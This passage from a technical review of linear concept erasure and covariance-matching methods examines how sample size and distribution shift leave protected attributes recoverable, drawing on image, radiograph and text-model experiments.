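√R(Σ₁) · max{ √(R(Σ₁)/n₁), √(R(Σ₀)/n₀), √(t/n_min), t/n_min }

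where n_min is the smaller of n₁ and n₀. The error therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and halving it takes four times as much data. That is fast by the standards of optimal transport. Without the restriction to affine maps, the known lower bound is of the order n^(−1/d), so in 768 dimensions halving the error could take 2^768 times as much data.

Flamary and colleagues describe their rate as dimension-free, but only the exponent in their bound is independent of the dimension d. If every eigenvalue lies between fixed constants c and C, the effective rank is at least dc/C, so the bound grows in proportion to d. The rough calculation above scales the same way. With identity covariances, a steered input lands about d/(2√(np(1 − p))) from where it should. For 10,000 balanced examples in 768 dimensions, that distance is about 7.7, while a typical input lies about 28 from its group mean.

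A low effective rank doesn't necessarily make the problem easy. Suppose both groups' covariances have one eigenvalue of 100 and 767 eigenvalues of 1. The effective rank is 867/100, or about 8.7, far below the dimension of 768. But the theorem's constant absorbs other factors from the proof, including one that multiplies the error in the target covariance. That factor is 1 when all eigenvalues are equal and 10,000 in this example. The proof also requires enough steered examples to estimate the small eigenvalues accurately, which here means more than 70 million, even if another unspecified constant is only 1. These conditions are sufficient and probably very loose, but they show that a user can't determine the required sample size from the effective rank alone.

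In experiments by Flamary and colleagues, the error fell at the expected 1/√n rate for random Gaussian groups in 2, 10 and 100 dimensions. They then estimated the map from handwritten digits to motion-blurred versions of them, with 784 pixels per image. The general affine map did badly with fewer examples than pixels and reached the expected rate from about 1,000 images. When they restricted the map to a convolution, which applies the same small filter everywhere in the image, it reached that rate from about ten. Because blurring is a convolution, the restriction removed parameters without adding error. Language-model representations have no obvious structure that would allow a similar restriction.

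### Why small eigenvalues cause trouble

The matrix A has to undo the steered group's own spread, so it involves the inverse of Σ̂₁. Inversion turns the smallest eigenvalues of Σ̂₁ into the largest, and sampling error distorts the small ones badly. Even if the true variance is 1 in every direction, the eigenvalues of a sample covariance range from roughly (1 − √(d/n₁))² to (1 + √(d/n₁))². With d = 768 and n₁ = 1,000 examples in the steered group, this range is 0.015 to 3.5.

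In some direction, the group therefore appears to have a variance of only 0.015. If the target covariance is known to be the identity, the map stretches this direction by a factor of 1/√0.015, or about 8, to bring the apparent variance up to 1. But the true variance is already 1, so on new inputs the stretched group has a standard deviation of about 8 in this direction. The map also multiplies any error in the steered group's mean along this direction by the same factor, so a bad covariance estimate can worsen linear leakage too. With 5,000 examples, the smallest eigenvalue is about 0.37, and the map stretches that direction by a factor of only about 1.6.

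If the group has no more examples than there are dimensions, some eigenvalues of its sample covariance are exactly zero. The covariance then has no inverse, so the formula for A is undefined.

### Shrinkage and other remedies

Shrinkage pulls the sample covariance matrix S towards a simpler matrix. *Covariance shrinkage for begginers with Python implementation* (2024) describes a popular version, which uses a multiple of the identity:

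Σ̂ = (1 − ρ)S + ρ(tr(S)/d)I

Here ρ lies between 0 and 1. The formula moves every eigenvalue a fraction ρ of the way to their average, which stays the same. In the case with 1,000 examples, ρ = 0.1 raises the smallest eigenvalue from 0.015 to 0.11 and reduces the stretch from 8 to 3.

Shrinkage biases the estimated covariances. Suppose the steered group has true variances of 1.99 and 0.01 in two directions, and the target group has a variance of 1 in both. Even with unlimited data, ρ = 0.1 makes the map treat 0.01 as 0.109, and the steered group ends up with a variance of 0.09 in that direction instead of 1. So ρ should fall as the sample grows. The best value depends on the true covariance, which the user doesn't know. According to the scikit-learn documentation page *Covariance estimation*, Ledoit and Wolf proposed a formula in 2004 for the value that minimises the mean squared error of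 the estimated covariance. This formula is a sensible default, but it doesn't target leakage, and a small squared error in the covariance doesn't guarantee a small error in its inverse.

Shrinkage has little downside for LEACE. It can't affect guardedness on the fitting data, for the reason given above, and with few examples it can reduce the unnecessary changes that overfitting causes. For mean-and-covariance matching, shrinkage makes the covariance match on the fitting data inexact, but it may improve the match on new data.

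Flamary and colleagues regularized less strongly for the digits, replacing each estimated covariance Σ̂ with (1 − α)Σ̂ + αI, where α = 10⁻⁶. This makes the matrix invertible but hardly corrects the small eigenvalues. A direction with zero sample variance gets a variance of 10⁻⁶, so if the target variance there is 1, the map stretches it by a factor of 1,000. The right size of α also depends on the units of the data, whereas the shrinkage formula adjusts to them through tr(S)/d.

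The user can also reduce the number of dimensions first. Singh and colleagues used principal component analysis to compress the representations of the language model Llama 2 7B from 4,096 dimensions to 768. This cuts the number of covariance entries from about 8.4 million to 295,296 and drops the directions with the least variance. It works well when a new classifier will take the compressed vectors as input. To steer the model itself, the user would have to add the discarded components back, which would restore any difference between the groups in those components.

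### What covariance matching achieved on biographies

Covariance matching can still be useful when the estimated covariances contain errors. In 2024, Singh and colleagues tested its effect on fairness using Bios, the dataset of biographies from 28 professions that they also used in their nearest-neighbour test. They steered the representations of men's biographies towards those of women's biographies and then trained a logistic regression to predict the profession. The table gives the root mean square, over all professions, of the gap in true positive rates between men and women.

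| Model | No intervention | LEACE | Means only | Means and covariances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.155 | 0.137 | 0.141 | 0.093 |
| GPT-2 | 0.168 | 0.093 | 0.094 | 0.070 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.143 | 0.133 | 0.139 | 0.085 |

For BERT and Llama 2, matching the means alone barely reduced the gap, while matching the covariances as well cut it by about 40%. For GPT-2, matching the means produced most of the reduction. Matching both lowered accuracy slightly, from 79.9% to 78.5% for BERT and from 67.6% to 66.0% for GPT-2.

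In their other fairness experiment, both maps reduced the bias by similar amounts. They classified the sentiment of tweets in African-American and Standard American English, and varied how strongly dialect and sentiment were correlated in the data.

These results measure how fairly a classifier treats the groups, not how well an attacker can recover gender. A covariance estimate can be accurate enough to narrow the gap in true positive rates and still leave plenty of information about gender that a quadratic attacker can use.

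### Matched covariances can add information about the class

*Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (Quirke and Belrose, 2025) derives QLEACE, a quadratic version of LEACE that gives all classes the same mean and covariance to guard against quadratic classifiers. It moves every class to a shared target chosen to minimise the mean squared change, rather than moving one group all the way to another. With a single coordinate, the target's standard deviation is the weighted average of the classes' standard deviations. For example, two equally common groups with the same mean and standard deviations of 1 and 3 would both end up with a standard deviation of 2. The mean squared change is 1, compared with 2 for squeezing the wider group to fit the narrower one.

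QLEACE applies a different affine map to each class, so it needs the label of every input. Like the gated steering maps, it can also add information about that label. For example, pixel values lie between 0 and 255, so all images fit inside a high-dimensional cube. Each class's map turns this cube into a different slanted box, and a flexible network can learn which box an image lies in. This information is in the higher moments, which matching the mean and covariance doesn't constrain.

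Quirke and Belrose trained image classifiers from scratch on erased data and measured the area under the learning curve, which is larger when the classes are harder to learn. On normalised images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, a simple feedforward network scored 7.14 without erasure, 8.49 after LEACE and 11.41 after QLEACE. For ConvNeXt V2, a modern convolutional network, the figures were 5.09, 5.20 and 1.67, so QLEACE made the classes much easier to learn. In their CIFAR-10 training runs, QLEACE at first slowed this type of network more than any other eraser did, but after about 16 epochs (passes through the data) the loss fell sharply and ended up lower than on the original images. Quirke and Belrose call this backfiring. Simple feedforward networks with two or three layers also backfired on another dataset, CIFARNet.

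Quirke and Belrose also tried a variant that doesn't need labels and applies the same projection to every image. After LEACE, it removes the directions in which the classes' covariances differ most. This can't add information about the class, but it leaves some of the quadratic information. In most cases the variant slowed learning less than LEACE alone, perhaps because removing the directions with the most variance partly normalises the data. They advise caution with all the quadratic erasers they tested, and consider LEACE the reliable choice for making a concept harder to learn.

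## How a change of population breaks the match

So far, the fitting data and the new inputs came from the same population, and interventions fell short only because the user had to estimate the population's means and covariances. We now assume that the estimates are perfect but the user applies the intervention to a different population, as when an eraser fitted on news articles runs on forum posts. P denotes the fitting population and Q the new one, and δ_P and δ_Q are their mean gaps.

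### What erasure and translation leave behind

LEACE moves inputs only along δ_P. In Q, the average moves of the two groups differ by some multiple c of δ_P, so the gap after erasure is

δ_Q − cδ_P, with c = [δ_PᵀΣ_P⁻¹δ_Q] / [δ_PᵀΣ_P⁻¹δ_P]

where Σ_P is the covariance matrix of P. If δ_Q equals kδ_P for some number k, then c = k and the gap disappears. If δ_Q points in any other direction, no multiple of δ_P can cancel it. Erasure therefore requires the gap to keep its direction (or reverse it), but not its length. Translation with a perfect gate always subtracts δ_P exactly once and leaves δ_Q − δ_P, so it requires the gap to keep both.

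In a two-dimensional example, the covariance within each group is the identity and δ_P = (2, 0), so LEACE replaces the first coordinate with a constant. The table shows the length of the remaining gap for four new populations, with the AUROC of the best linear score for Gaussian groups in brackets.

| δ_Q | After erasure | After translation |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 0 (0.50) | 1 (0.76) |
| (2, 1) | 1 (0.76) | 1 (0.76) |
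| (1, 1) | 1 (0.76) | 1.41 (0.84) |
| (−2, 0) | 0 (0.50) | 4 (0.998) |

In the last row, the concept has reversed its direction. Translation then pushes the groups further apart and doubles the gap.

Translation never leaks less than erasure, either in this table or in general. The LEACE eraser removes any multiple of δ_P added to its input, so r(x − δ_P) = r(x). An attacker who has the translated representations can therefore run the eraser on them and get exactly the erased ones. Every attack that works after erasure, linear or not, also works after translation. This holds for any population and any gate, as long as both methods use the same δ_P. It concerns only leakage, and people who steer a model usually care more about its behavior.

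In coordinates where the covariance within each group is the identity, erasure leaves a gap of length |δ_Q| sin θ, where θ is the angle between δ_P and δ_Q. If δ_Q has length 2 and θ is 10 degrees, the remaining gap is 0.35, which gives an AUROC of 0.60 for Gaussian groups. The remaining gap can't be longer than δ_Q − δ_P, because the eraser sends δ_P to zero. A user with good reason to believe that the gap has changed by at most 0.1 standard deviations can therefore expect an AUROC of at most 0.53 for Gaussian groups.

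Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021), in *Impossibility results for fair representations*, consider demographic parity, which requires a classifier to accept the same share of both groups. They show that any classifier that doesn't give everyone the same answer fails badly in some population, such as one containing only members of one group whom it accepts and members of the other whom it rejects. The same construction makes the group means unequal for any representation that isn't constant, so no useful edit can guard a concept in every population. The constructed population is extreme, and a guarantee for a narrower range of populations is still possible.

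### When both groups move together

Suppose Q differs from P only in that every representation has moved by the same vector t, perhaps because all the new texts are more formal. Both group means move by t, so the gap between them stays the same. The mean μ in the LEACE formula is now wrong, but this error adds the same constant to both groups. Erasure therefore still matches the means, and so does translation with a perfect gate.

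A real gate can fail, however. Put the group means of P at (1, 0) for inputs with the concept and (−1, 0) for the rest, and use the rule of Singh and colleagues, which steers an input if it is closer to the mean of the group with the concept. This rule selects inputs whose first coordinate is positive. In P, it misses 16% of the inputs with the concept and wrongly selects 16% of the others. If both groups move by (1, 0), it misses only 2% but wrongly selects 50%. With a miss rate m and a false-alarm rate f in Q, the gap after translation is

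δ_Q − (1 − m − f)δ_P

so in this example it grows from 0.63 to 1.05. If the groups move much further in the same direction, the gate selects everything and the full gap of 2 remains. A move of (0, 1) would do no harm, because this gate ignores the second coordinate.

Mean-and-covariance matching can fail even with a perfect gate. Its map multiplies the steered group's shift by the matrix A but leaves the target group's shift unchanged, so if both groups shift by t, their means end up (A − I)t apart. For example, in one dimension, if the steered group has a standard deviation of 1 and the target group has a standard deviation of 2, then A = 2. If both groups shift by 1, the steered group's mean ends up 1 too high, which is half a standard deviation after steering and gives an AUROC of 0.64 if the groups are Gaussian.

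### A change in the mix of subgroups

If the share of inputs that have the concept changes but each group keeps its own distribution, mean matching still holds because the group means don't change. The overall covariance changes, but LEACE matches the means with any covariance matrix. Different group sizes alone don't affect demographic parity either, because Lechner and colleagues define it by comparing acceptance rates within each group. This makes one of their examples misleading. In it, the training data has 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from the other, while a bank branch has 80 and 37 applicants.

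The match can break when the make-up of the groups changes. In the chest radiographs that He and colleagues used, the concept is a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. About 39% of the 3,196 images with a collapsed lung show a tube, compared with 1% of the other images. The difference between the average image with a tube and the average image without one therefore includes much of what a collapsed lung looks like.

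The law of total covariance separates these two parts. Let W be a second binary label, such as the diagnosis, and let q be the share of inputs with W = 1. Within the subgroup W = w, let c_w be the covariance between representation and concept, ρ_w the share of inputs with the concept, and ν_w the mean representation. Then

Cov(x, z) = (1 − q)c₀ + qc₁ + q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(ν₁ − ν₀)

The first two terms come from differences within the subgroups. The last comes from the association between the labels, and it points from one subgroup mean to the other. LEACE removes only the direction of the sum, so it can leave a gap inside each subgroup.

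He and colleagues proved that no other eraser can avoid this conflict if W and the concept are associated and the eraser keeps some linear information about W. Suppose that an eraser guards the concept within both subgroups. The mean of any affine score then depends only on W. Call it g₁ for W = 1 and g₀ for W = 0. If W = 1 for a share π₁ of the inputs with the concept and a share π₀ of the others, the score's means in these two groups differ by

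(π₁ − π₀)(g₁ − g₀)

Guarding the concept in the whole population requires this difference to be zero. The association makes π₁ different from π₀, so g₁ must equal g₀, and the score's mean no longer depends on W. An eraser that guards chest tubes in the whole population must therefore either remove the linear evidence of collapsed lungs or leave linear evidence of tubes among patients with the same diagnosis. The result applies only to linear scores, so a nonlinear classifier may still detect collapsed lungs.

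A separate lemma states that LEACE leaves no gap in a subgroup exactly when c_w is parallel to the erased direction. This is the condition derived above for a new population, with the subgroup as Q. The condition can fail even when W and the concept are independent. Suppose two equally large subgroups have gaps of (2, 0) and (0, 2), and the concept is equally common in both. The overall gap is (1, 1), and erasing that direction leaves (1, −1) in one subgroup and (−1, 1) in the other. With Gaussian noise of variance 1 in each coordinate, a linear score then reaches an AUROC of 0.84 within each subgroup, although the overall means are equal.

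He and colleagues derived these results for a single population. The results also imply, though the paper doesn't discuss it, that an eraser fitted on a mixed population can leave the concept linearly predictable when used on one subgroup or a different mix. Suppose the first coordinate has a mean of 2 if W = 1 and 0 otherwise. The second has a mean of 2 if the input has the concept and 0 otherwise. Both also contain independent Gaussian noise with variance 1. In the fitting population, W = 1 for 80% of the inputs with the concept and 20% of the rest, so the mean gap is (1.2, 2). The table shows how well the best linear score recovers the concept after LEACE has erased that direction.

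| Population | W = 1 with the concept | W = 1 without it | Mean gap before erasure | AUROC after erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting mix | 80% | 20% | (1.2, 2) | 0.51 |
| W unrelated to the concept | 50% | 50% | (0, 2) | 0.71 |
| Only W = 1 | 100% | 100% | (0, 2) | 0.77 |
| Association reversed | 20% | 80% | (−1.2, 2) | 0.88 |

Inputs with the same two labels have the same distribution in every row, and only the proportions differ. Before erasure, the second coordinate alone gives an AUROC of 0.92 in all four populations, so with the association reversed, the eraser provides little protection. (The value for the fitting mix isn't exactly 0.50 because equal means don't make every score uninformative under AUROC.)

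He and colleagues also derived an eraser for this situation, task-conditional LEACE, which removes the gaps of both subgroups. It applies one map to all inputs and needs the label W only for fitting. In the example, it keeps the first coordinate and replaces the second with a linear function of the first, which adds no information. The means within each subgroup then stay equal however the proportions change, although a change in the distribution within a subgroup could still break the match. As a tradeoff, the overall means differ. In the fitting mix, the first coordinate still predicts the concept with an AUROC of 0.75, but only because it reveals W.

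### Telling a shift from estimation error

An eraser can leave a gap in Q because of estimation error, distribution shift, or both. Two tests help tell these causes apart, and both need labelled examples from Q.

A learning curve is one way to separate estimation error from the effect of the shift. The user fits the eraser on larger and larger samples from P and measures the gap that each version leaves in Q. Once the sample size n is large enough, the part of the squared gap due to estimation error falls in proportion to 1/n, while the part due to the shift stays. The table gives approximate squared gaps for balanced groups in 768 dimensions under the shift from (2, 0) to (2, 1), which leaves a squared gap of 1 even with perfect estimates.

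| Fitting examples | Squared gap without a shift | Squared gap with the shift |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 40,000 | 0.08 | 1.08 |
| 160,000 | 0.02 | 1.02 |

The same curve on held-out data from P should keep falling, which makes it a useful control.

A curve can also level off because of sampling error in the test sample. With 10,000 balanced examples, this error adds about 0.31 to the measured squared gap. Unless the user subtracts this amount, it looks like the effect of a shift.

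For a weak concept, the curve may also be nearly flat at the start. The weak-concept formula implies that erasure leaves a share d/(d + κ) of the squared gap, where κ is the squared gap divided by the sampling variance of each coordinate of the estimated gap. *Detecting a Shift Is Not Enough* (Aimoldin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that for Gaussian groups in whitened coordinates, the exact average share is between (d − 1)/(d + κ) and d/(d + κ). κ grows in proportion to n, but the share hardly falls until κ approaches d. For a squared gap of 0.1 in 768 dimensions, going from 1,000 to 4,000 balanced examples reduces the share only from 97% to 88%.

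The curve also levels off if the additional examples come from the same few people. Aimoldin and colleagues showed this with brain recordings of 85 people who slept with a clinical device and a wearable headband at the same time. The concept to be erased was which device made the recording. An eraser fitted on 128 half-minute segments from one person left 69% of the squared gap in new people, because the difference between the devices varies from person to person. Erasers fitted on four people left about half, and those fitted on 32 left 12.5%. To detect a shift with a learning curve, the user should therefore add new people, authors or hospitals rather than more examples from the same ones.

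In these recordings, subtracting the estimated gap (translation) did worse than erasing its direction at every sample size. With eight segments per person and fewer than 12 people, translation left a larger gap than no correction.

The other test compares the eraser with one refitted on an equally large sample from Q. If the refitted eraser leaves a much smaller gap on new data from Q, the populations probably differ. The samples should be the same size because refitting on a small sample can look useless even when the populations differ. Suppose the old eraser has perfect estimates of P and leaves a squared gap of 1 out of 5, as in the shift from (2, 0) to (2, 1). By the weak-concept formula, a refitted eraser in 768 dimensions needs more than about 2,500 balanced examples from Q to do better.

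A gap in Q can be statistically significant even when the user has too little data to remove it. According to Aimoldin and colleagues, detecting a gap requires κ to be much larger than √d, but removing a fixed share of it by erasing one direction requires κ to be on the order of d. With d = 256 and κ = 128, a test at the 5% level detects the gap with probability 0.999, but even the best linear edit that removes one direction leaves about two thirds of the squared gap.

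He and colleagues used refitting to separate two causes of leakage within diagnoses. With an eraser fitted on other patients, a linear attacker had an AUROC of 0.608 among patients without a collapsed lung and 0.604 among those with one. Refitting LEACE on the images to be released lowered these values to 0.564 and 0.530. Refitting made the overall means exactly equal on those images, so the remaining leakage comes from the mismatch between overall and within-diagnosis gaps. Refitting task-conditional LEACE in the same way gave 0.502 and 0.483.

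### When the shift is itself a linear map

Refitting on Q requires concept labels for Q, which the user may not have. Flamary and colleagues proved a bound for one kind of shift that the user can correct without those labels. They assume that a map T(x) = Bx + b, where B is symmetric and positive definite, turns the old population P into the new population Q, and that every input keeps its label. T is then the map used in mean-and-covariance matching, except that it connects whole populations instead of the two groups, so the user can estimate it from the overall means and covariances of P and Q.

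Let f be a classifier trained on P. To classify an input from Q, the user first sends it back to P with the inverse of the estimated map T̂ and then applies f. The expected loss R satisfies

R_Q(f ∘ T̂⁻¹) ≤ R_P(f) + M_f M_L ‖Â⁻¹‖ · d(T, T̂)

M_f and M_L limit how quickly the classifier's output and the loss can change, and ‖Â⁻¹‖ is the largest factor by which the inverse map stretches a vector. d(T, T̂) is the average distance between the true and estimated maps' outputs for the same input. Under the conditions in the previous section, this distance shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so with enough unlabelled data the classifier does almost as well on Q as on P.

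Bounds for arbitrary shifts are weaker. *Learning representations that are closed-form Monge mapping optimal* (Struckmeier, Redko and colleagues, 2023) restates the standard one, which adds two terms to the loss on P. One measures how far apart the populations are, and the other is the smallest total loss that any single classifier can achieve on both. More data doesn't remove either term. Flamary and colleagues avoid both by assuming that a map can undo the shift completely.

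In a test of the method on simulated ten-dimensional data, a classifier trained on P was right only half the time on Q. After the inputs were mapped back, its error rate approached the lowest possible as the samples grew. In an experiment with blurred digits, a network trained on sharp images eventually did as well on blurred images as a network trained on them.

For mean matching, the bound applies most directly to the gate, which is also a classifier trained on P. An eraser can also benefit, although Flamary and colleagues don't discuss erasure. The map changes the gap from δ_P to Bδ_P, which may point in a different direction. Mapping the inputs back to P restores δ_P, which the old eraser removes. If the map is estimated, the match is only approximate.

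Struckmeier and colleagues call their version of the bound a best case and consider the assumed linear relationship unlikely for real data. They instead train neural networks to produce new representations in which the two populations are nearly related by an affine map. A new classifier can use these representations, but steering a model would require carrying the map back to the original space, and Struckmeier and colleagues leave open how to do this.

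Even a linear shift, such as a rotation, violates the assumption if its matrix isn't symmetric and positive definite. Suppose a quarter turn changes the gap between the group means from (2, 0) to (0, 2), while the covariance within each group remains the identity. The estimated map then matches the overall means and covariances perfectly by stretching one axis and shrinking the other. Because this map doesn't rotate the data, the old eraser still removes the first coordinate, and the concept remains fully readable from the second.

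A change in how common the concept is also violates the assumption, and correcting for it can do harm. *Optimal Transport for Multi-source Domain Adaptation under Target Shift* (Redko, Flamary and colleagues, 2018) shows that when class proportions differ, optimal transport moves some inputs of one class onto the other. The affine map has a similar problem. Suppose inputs with the concept are Gaussian with mean 1, those without it are Gaussian with mean −1, both have variance 1, and a gate selects positive values. The two groups are equally common in P, but 90% of Q has the concept. Without correction, the gate misses 16% of the inputs with the concept in both populations. But the overall mean is 0 in P and 0.8 in Q, and the estimated map corrects for this difference as if the whole population had moved. After the correction, the gate selects only inputs above 0.8 and misses 42% of those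 with the concept.

Redko and colleagues solve this problem by estimating the new proportions from unlabelled data. They choose the class weights that bring the reweighted old population closest to the new one, and prove that with unlimited data these weights equal the true proportions if no class is a mixture of the others. Their method assumes that each class has the same distribution in all populations. If that is true of the two concept groups, the mean gap hasn't changed, and erasure and translation need no correction.

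## Experiments that measure erased concepts on held-out data

The calculations so far assume independent examples and Gaussian groups, but real representations satisfy neither assumption. Two experiments by He and colleagues, one on photographs of faces and one on chest radiographs, show how well the theory predicts leakage on new people. Smaller studies cover text and speech.

### Separate people for the eraser, the attacker and the test

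A linear attacker can learn nothing from the data used to fit the eraser, so He and colleagues used different people for the eraser, the attacker and the final test. They split the people in CelebA into five groups and tested on each group in turn. They used 80% of the remaining people for the eraser and 20% for the attacker, setting aside a tenth of each share for tuning. Each eraser learned from about 93,200 photographs of 4,700 people, and each attacker from about 23,300 photographs of 1,170 others.

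The researchers used two kinds of attacker, a logistic regression and a neural network with two hidden layers, and averaged the network's predictions over three training runs. Both kinds trained only on erased representations. In some tests they also received a second label.

That second label is an attribute that the recipient of the data may legitimately predict. He and colleagues drew 100 pairs of attributes, one to erase and one to keep, from the 34 that at least 5% of the photographs have. They analysed the 85 pairs for which every test part contained at least 100 photographs of each combination. They explored the data on a fifth of the people and fixed their hypotheses before using the rest. The four image models, CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and MAE, were trained in different ways, but all produce 768-dimensional representations.

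### New faces: the linear leak is about as small as expected

The table compares the linear attacker's average AUROC on unseen people, 0.538 to 0.554 depending on the model, with the values the theory predicts for 93,200 independent photographs. The middle column gives the reference value for an attacker who knows the direction of the residual mean gap. The last column applies the earlier rough correction for an attacker who must learn that direction from a quarter as many examples.

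| Share with the attribute | Known direction | Learned direction |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| 25% | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| 10% | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| 5% | 0.62 | 0.55 |

The measured values fall below most of the middle column and near the top of the last one. The attackers therefore did slightly better than the theory predicts for a typical mix of attributes, probably because the photographs aren't independent. Suppose that a tenth of the variance within each group comes from differences between people, and that the attribute is the same in all of a person's photographs. With 20 photographs per person, the sampling variance of the means is then 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times as large as for independent photographs. This raises the learned-direction value from 0.52 to 0.54 for an attribute that half the people have. Estimation error can therefore explain the whole linear leak, but the experiment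 doesn't prove that it does, because every eraser had the same amount of fitting data.

Erasure should leak more when the sample is smaller, and it does. *A Rank-One Bypass of Fixed Linear Erasure* (Sharma and Khattar, 2026) reports that after LEACE was fitted to 512-dimensional image features, linear accuracy was about 0.508 on the fitting data and 0.585 to 0.598 on held-out data. The same rough calculation predicts 0.60, assuming the eraser and the attacker each had 4,000 balanced examples, the size of the fitting sample in the paper's main experiments.

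In the CelebA experiment, LEACE barely hindered the neural network, which reached 0.863 to 0.903. Among photographs with the same value of the second attribute, the stronger of the two attackers kept 91.5% to 97.3% of the advantage over chance that it had on the original representations. Fitting LEACE on more data would hardly reduce this nonlinear leakage, and erasers that target nonlinear attackers also have estimation problems. Chowdhury, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, propose one that needs the full distribution of the representations, which they say may be difficult to estimate when data are scarce.

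Knowing the second attribute also helps a linear attacker. For CLIP, such an attacker reached 0.579 on average, and 0.619 on the one-third of pairs whose two attributes were most strongly associated. This reflects the mismatch between overall and within-subgroup gaps described in the previous section, in addition to estimation error.

### Chest radiographs: separating the causes of leakage

The radiographs come from CANDID-PTX, a collection of 19,237 images from Dunedin Hospital in New Zealand. He et al. erased the presence of a chest tube, which reveals past treatment, and kept the diagnosis of a collapsed lung. They again split the data into eraser, attacker and test sets, but this time by patient. They fitted each eraser on about 11,100 images, or 14 per dimension, compared with 121 for the faces. The main image model was RAD-DINO, which was trained on other chest radiographs.

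Before erasure, a linear attacker who knew the diagnosis had an average AUROC of 0.822 among patients with the same diagnosis. LEACE reduced this to 0.606. The previous section gave some results of refitting the erasers on the images to be released, which include the test patients but not the attacker's training patients. Refitting removes estimation error. The table adds results for task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE) on new patients. All values are the linear attacker's AUROC on the test patients.

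| Eraser | Fitted on | No collapsed lung | Collapsed lung |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | Other patients | 0.608 | 0.604 |
| LEACE | Released images | 0.564 | 0.530 |
| TC-LEACE | Other patients | 0.651 | 0.594 |
| TC-LEACE | Released images | 0.502 | 0.483 |

Nearly all the linear leakage under TC-LEACE comes from estimation error, since it disappears when the eraser is fitted on the release. The attacker's scores aren't exactly 0.5 because the means match over the whole release, while the scores cover only the test patients. The two other image models behaved similarly. On new patients without a collapsed lung, the attacker scored 0.666 for DINOv2 and 0.635 for BiomedCLIP after TC-LEACE, and refitting the eraser on the release lowered these scores to 0.539 and 0.497.

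The worst figure in the table, 0.651, comes from the group with the least data. TC-LEACE estimates one direction for each diagnosis, and only about 100 of its fitting images show a tube without a collapsed lung, while about 720 show both. If the squared gap within each diagnosis were 4, the weak-concept formula predicts that erasing the estimated direction would leave about 66% of the squared gap among patients without a collapsed lung and 30% among the others. The real percentages are probably lower, because TC-LEACE removes both directions from every image, so the direction estimated from one group also helps reduce the gap in the other. Ordinary LEACE needs only one direction and estimates it from about 820 images with a tube. It therefore leaked less than TC-LEACE on new patients without a collapsed lung, even though this is the wrong direction to erase.

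LEACE stays above chance even on its own fitting data because of that wrong target. An eraser that matches the overall means but keeps linear evidence of collapsed lungs must leave linear evidence of tubes among patients with the same diagnosis (see the previous section). This conflict arises from the association between tubes and collapsed lungs, which is strong here. About 88% of the images with a tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the images without a tube.

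The remaining excesses of 0.064 and 0.030 are small for data this noisy. When He and colleagues shuffled the tube labels among the attacker's training patients with the same diagnosis, the stronger of the two attackers still reached 0.578 at the 97.5th percentile. The theory predicts an excess, and all three image models show one for both diagnoses, but these results aren't independent because they come from the same patients.

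Refitting also shows how much of the neural network's success comes from estimation error. After LEACE, its average AUROC within diagnoses was 0.771 on new patients and 0.740 when the eraser was refitted on the release, so most of this leakage doesn't come from estimation error. After TC-LEACE, the figures were about 0.77 and 0.655, so the network had gained a good deal from the poorly estimated means. The leakage that remained after this refitting is mainly nonlinear.

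### Subtracting the mean gap made tubes easier to detect

He and colleagues also tested orthogonalization, a method other researchers had proposed for medical images. It uses linear regression to predict each representation from the protected label, then subtracts the prediction. For a binary label, this is the same as the mean-matching translation with a perfect gate, apart from a constant shift of all images.

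The neural network then detected tubes better than without any intervention. Its AUROC within diagnoses rose from 0.877 to 0.944 for RAD-DINO, from 0.814 to 0.880 for DINOv2 and from 0.803 to 0.946 for BiomedCLIP.

Much of the overall mean gap reflects the disease, because the share of images with a collapsed lung differs by 77 percentage points between images with and without a tube. Translation therefore moves every image with a tube roughly 77% of the way from the average image with a collapsed lung towards the average image without a collapsed lung. An attacker who knows the diagnosis can look for collapsed lungs that appear too healthy to detect which images had a tube. Translation thus added information about the concept on real images from new patients, as it did in the small examples in earlier sections.

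### The cost to diagnosis as an indirect measure

Erasing the chest-tube concept also made collapsed lungs harder to detect with a linear classifier. Its AUROC fell from 0.907 to 0.731 after LEACE, but only to 0.865 after TC-LEACE. A neural network's AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.918 to 0.897 after LEACE and 0.903 after TC-LEACE.

The linear loss gives evidence about the residual gap, because exact mean matching would force a predictable loss. Suppose that, among patients with the same tube status, a linear score separates collapsed lungs from other images by a distance D. If the two tube groups have the same average score, images with a tube must score 0.77D lower than images without one that have the same diagnosis. A collapsed lung with a tube then scores only 0.23D above an image with neither. In the experiment, the AUROC for distinguishing these two kinds of image fell from 0.949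 to 0.614.

Assuming exact mean matching, He and colleagues predicted that LEACE would lower the overall AUROC by 0.153 through comparisons between images with different tube status. The actual drop was 0.128, smaller than predicted because LEACE hadn't fully matched the means on new patients. When the researchers added the measured remaining gap between the means to the calculation, the prediction error fell to 0.002.

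They checked this explanation in a simulation with 64-dimensional Gaussian representations. Across 27 settings, they varied how strongly the two labels were associated, the angle between the labels' directions, and how many random directions they removed after LEACE. With 40,000 examples, or 625 per dimension, the prediction was off by 0.003 on average and by at most 0.011. With about 31 examples per dimension, it overestimated the loss by 0.017 to 0.029. Including the measured residual gap reduced this error to between 0.001 and 0.003.

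The simulation supports the view that a small fitting sample leaves a gap on new data, but it doesn't provide another leakage figure because it measures how useful the representations remain, not how well an attacker does. On CelebA, with 121 photographs per dimension, the prediction's average error was only 0.0018 to 0.0029. This is a weaker test because most of the attribute pairs are only loosely associated and had little accuracy to lose.

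TC-LEACE's advantage also depends on how strong the association is. On CelebA, it avoided about two thirds of this damage for the most strongly associated third of pairs, but its improvement across all 85 pairs didn't pass the significance test chosen in advance.

### What the two experiments leave open

All the radiographs come from one hospital. The tests use new patients from that hospital, so they don't measure how well erasure works at a hospital with different scanners or a different patient population. The faces also come from a single collection, and both experiments cover only binary labels.

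The confidence intervals also don't reflect how much the results would change with a different set of fitting patients, because He and colleagues resampled the people in the test data without refitting the erasers and attackers. This could matter a lot when one of the directions is estimated from 100 images. The comparison between refitted and original erasers is exploratory, since the researchers added it after the main experiment.

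### Text models: biographies on held-out data

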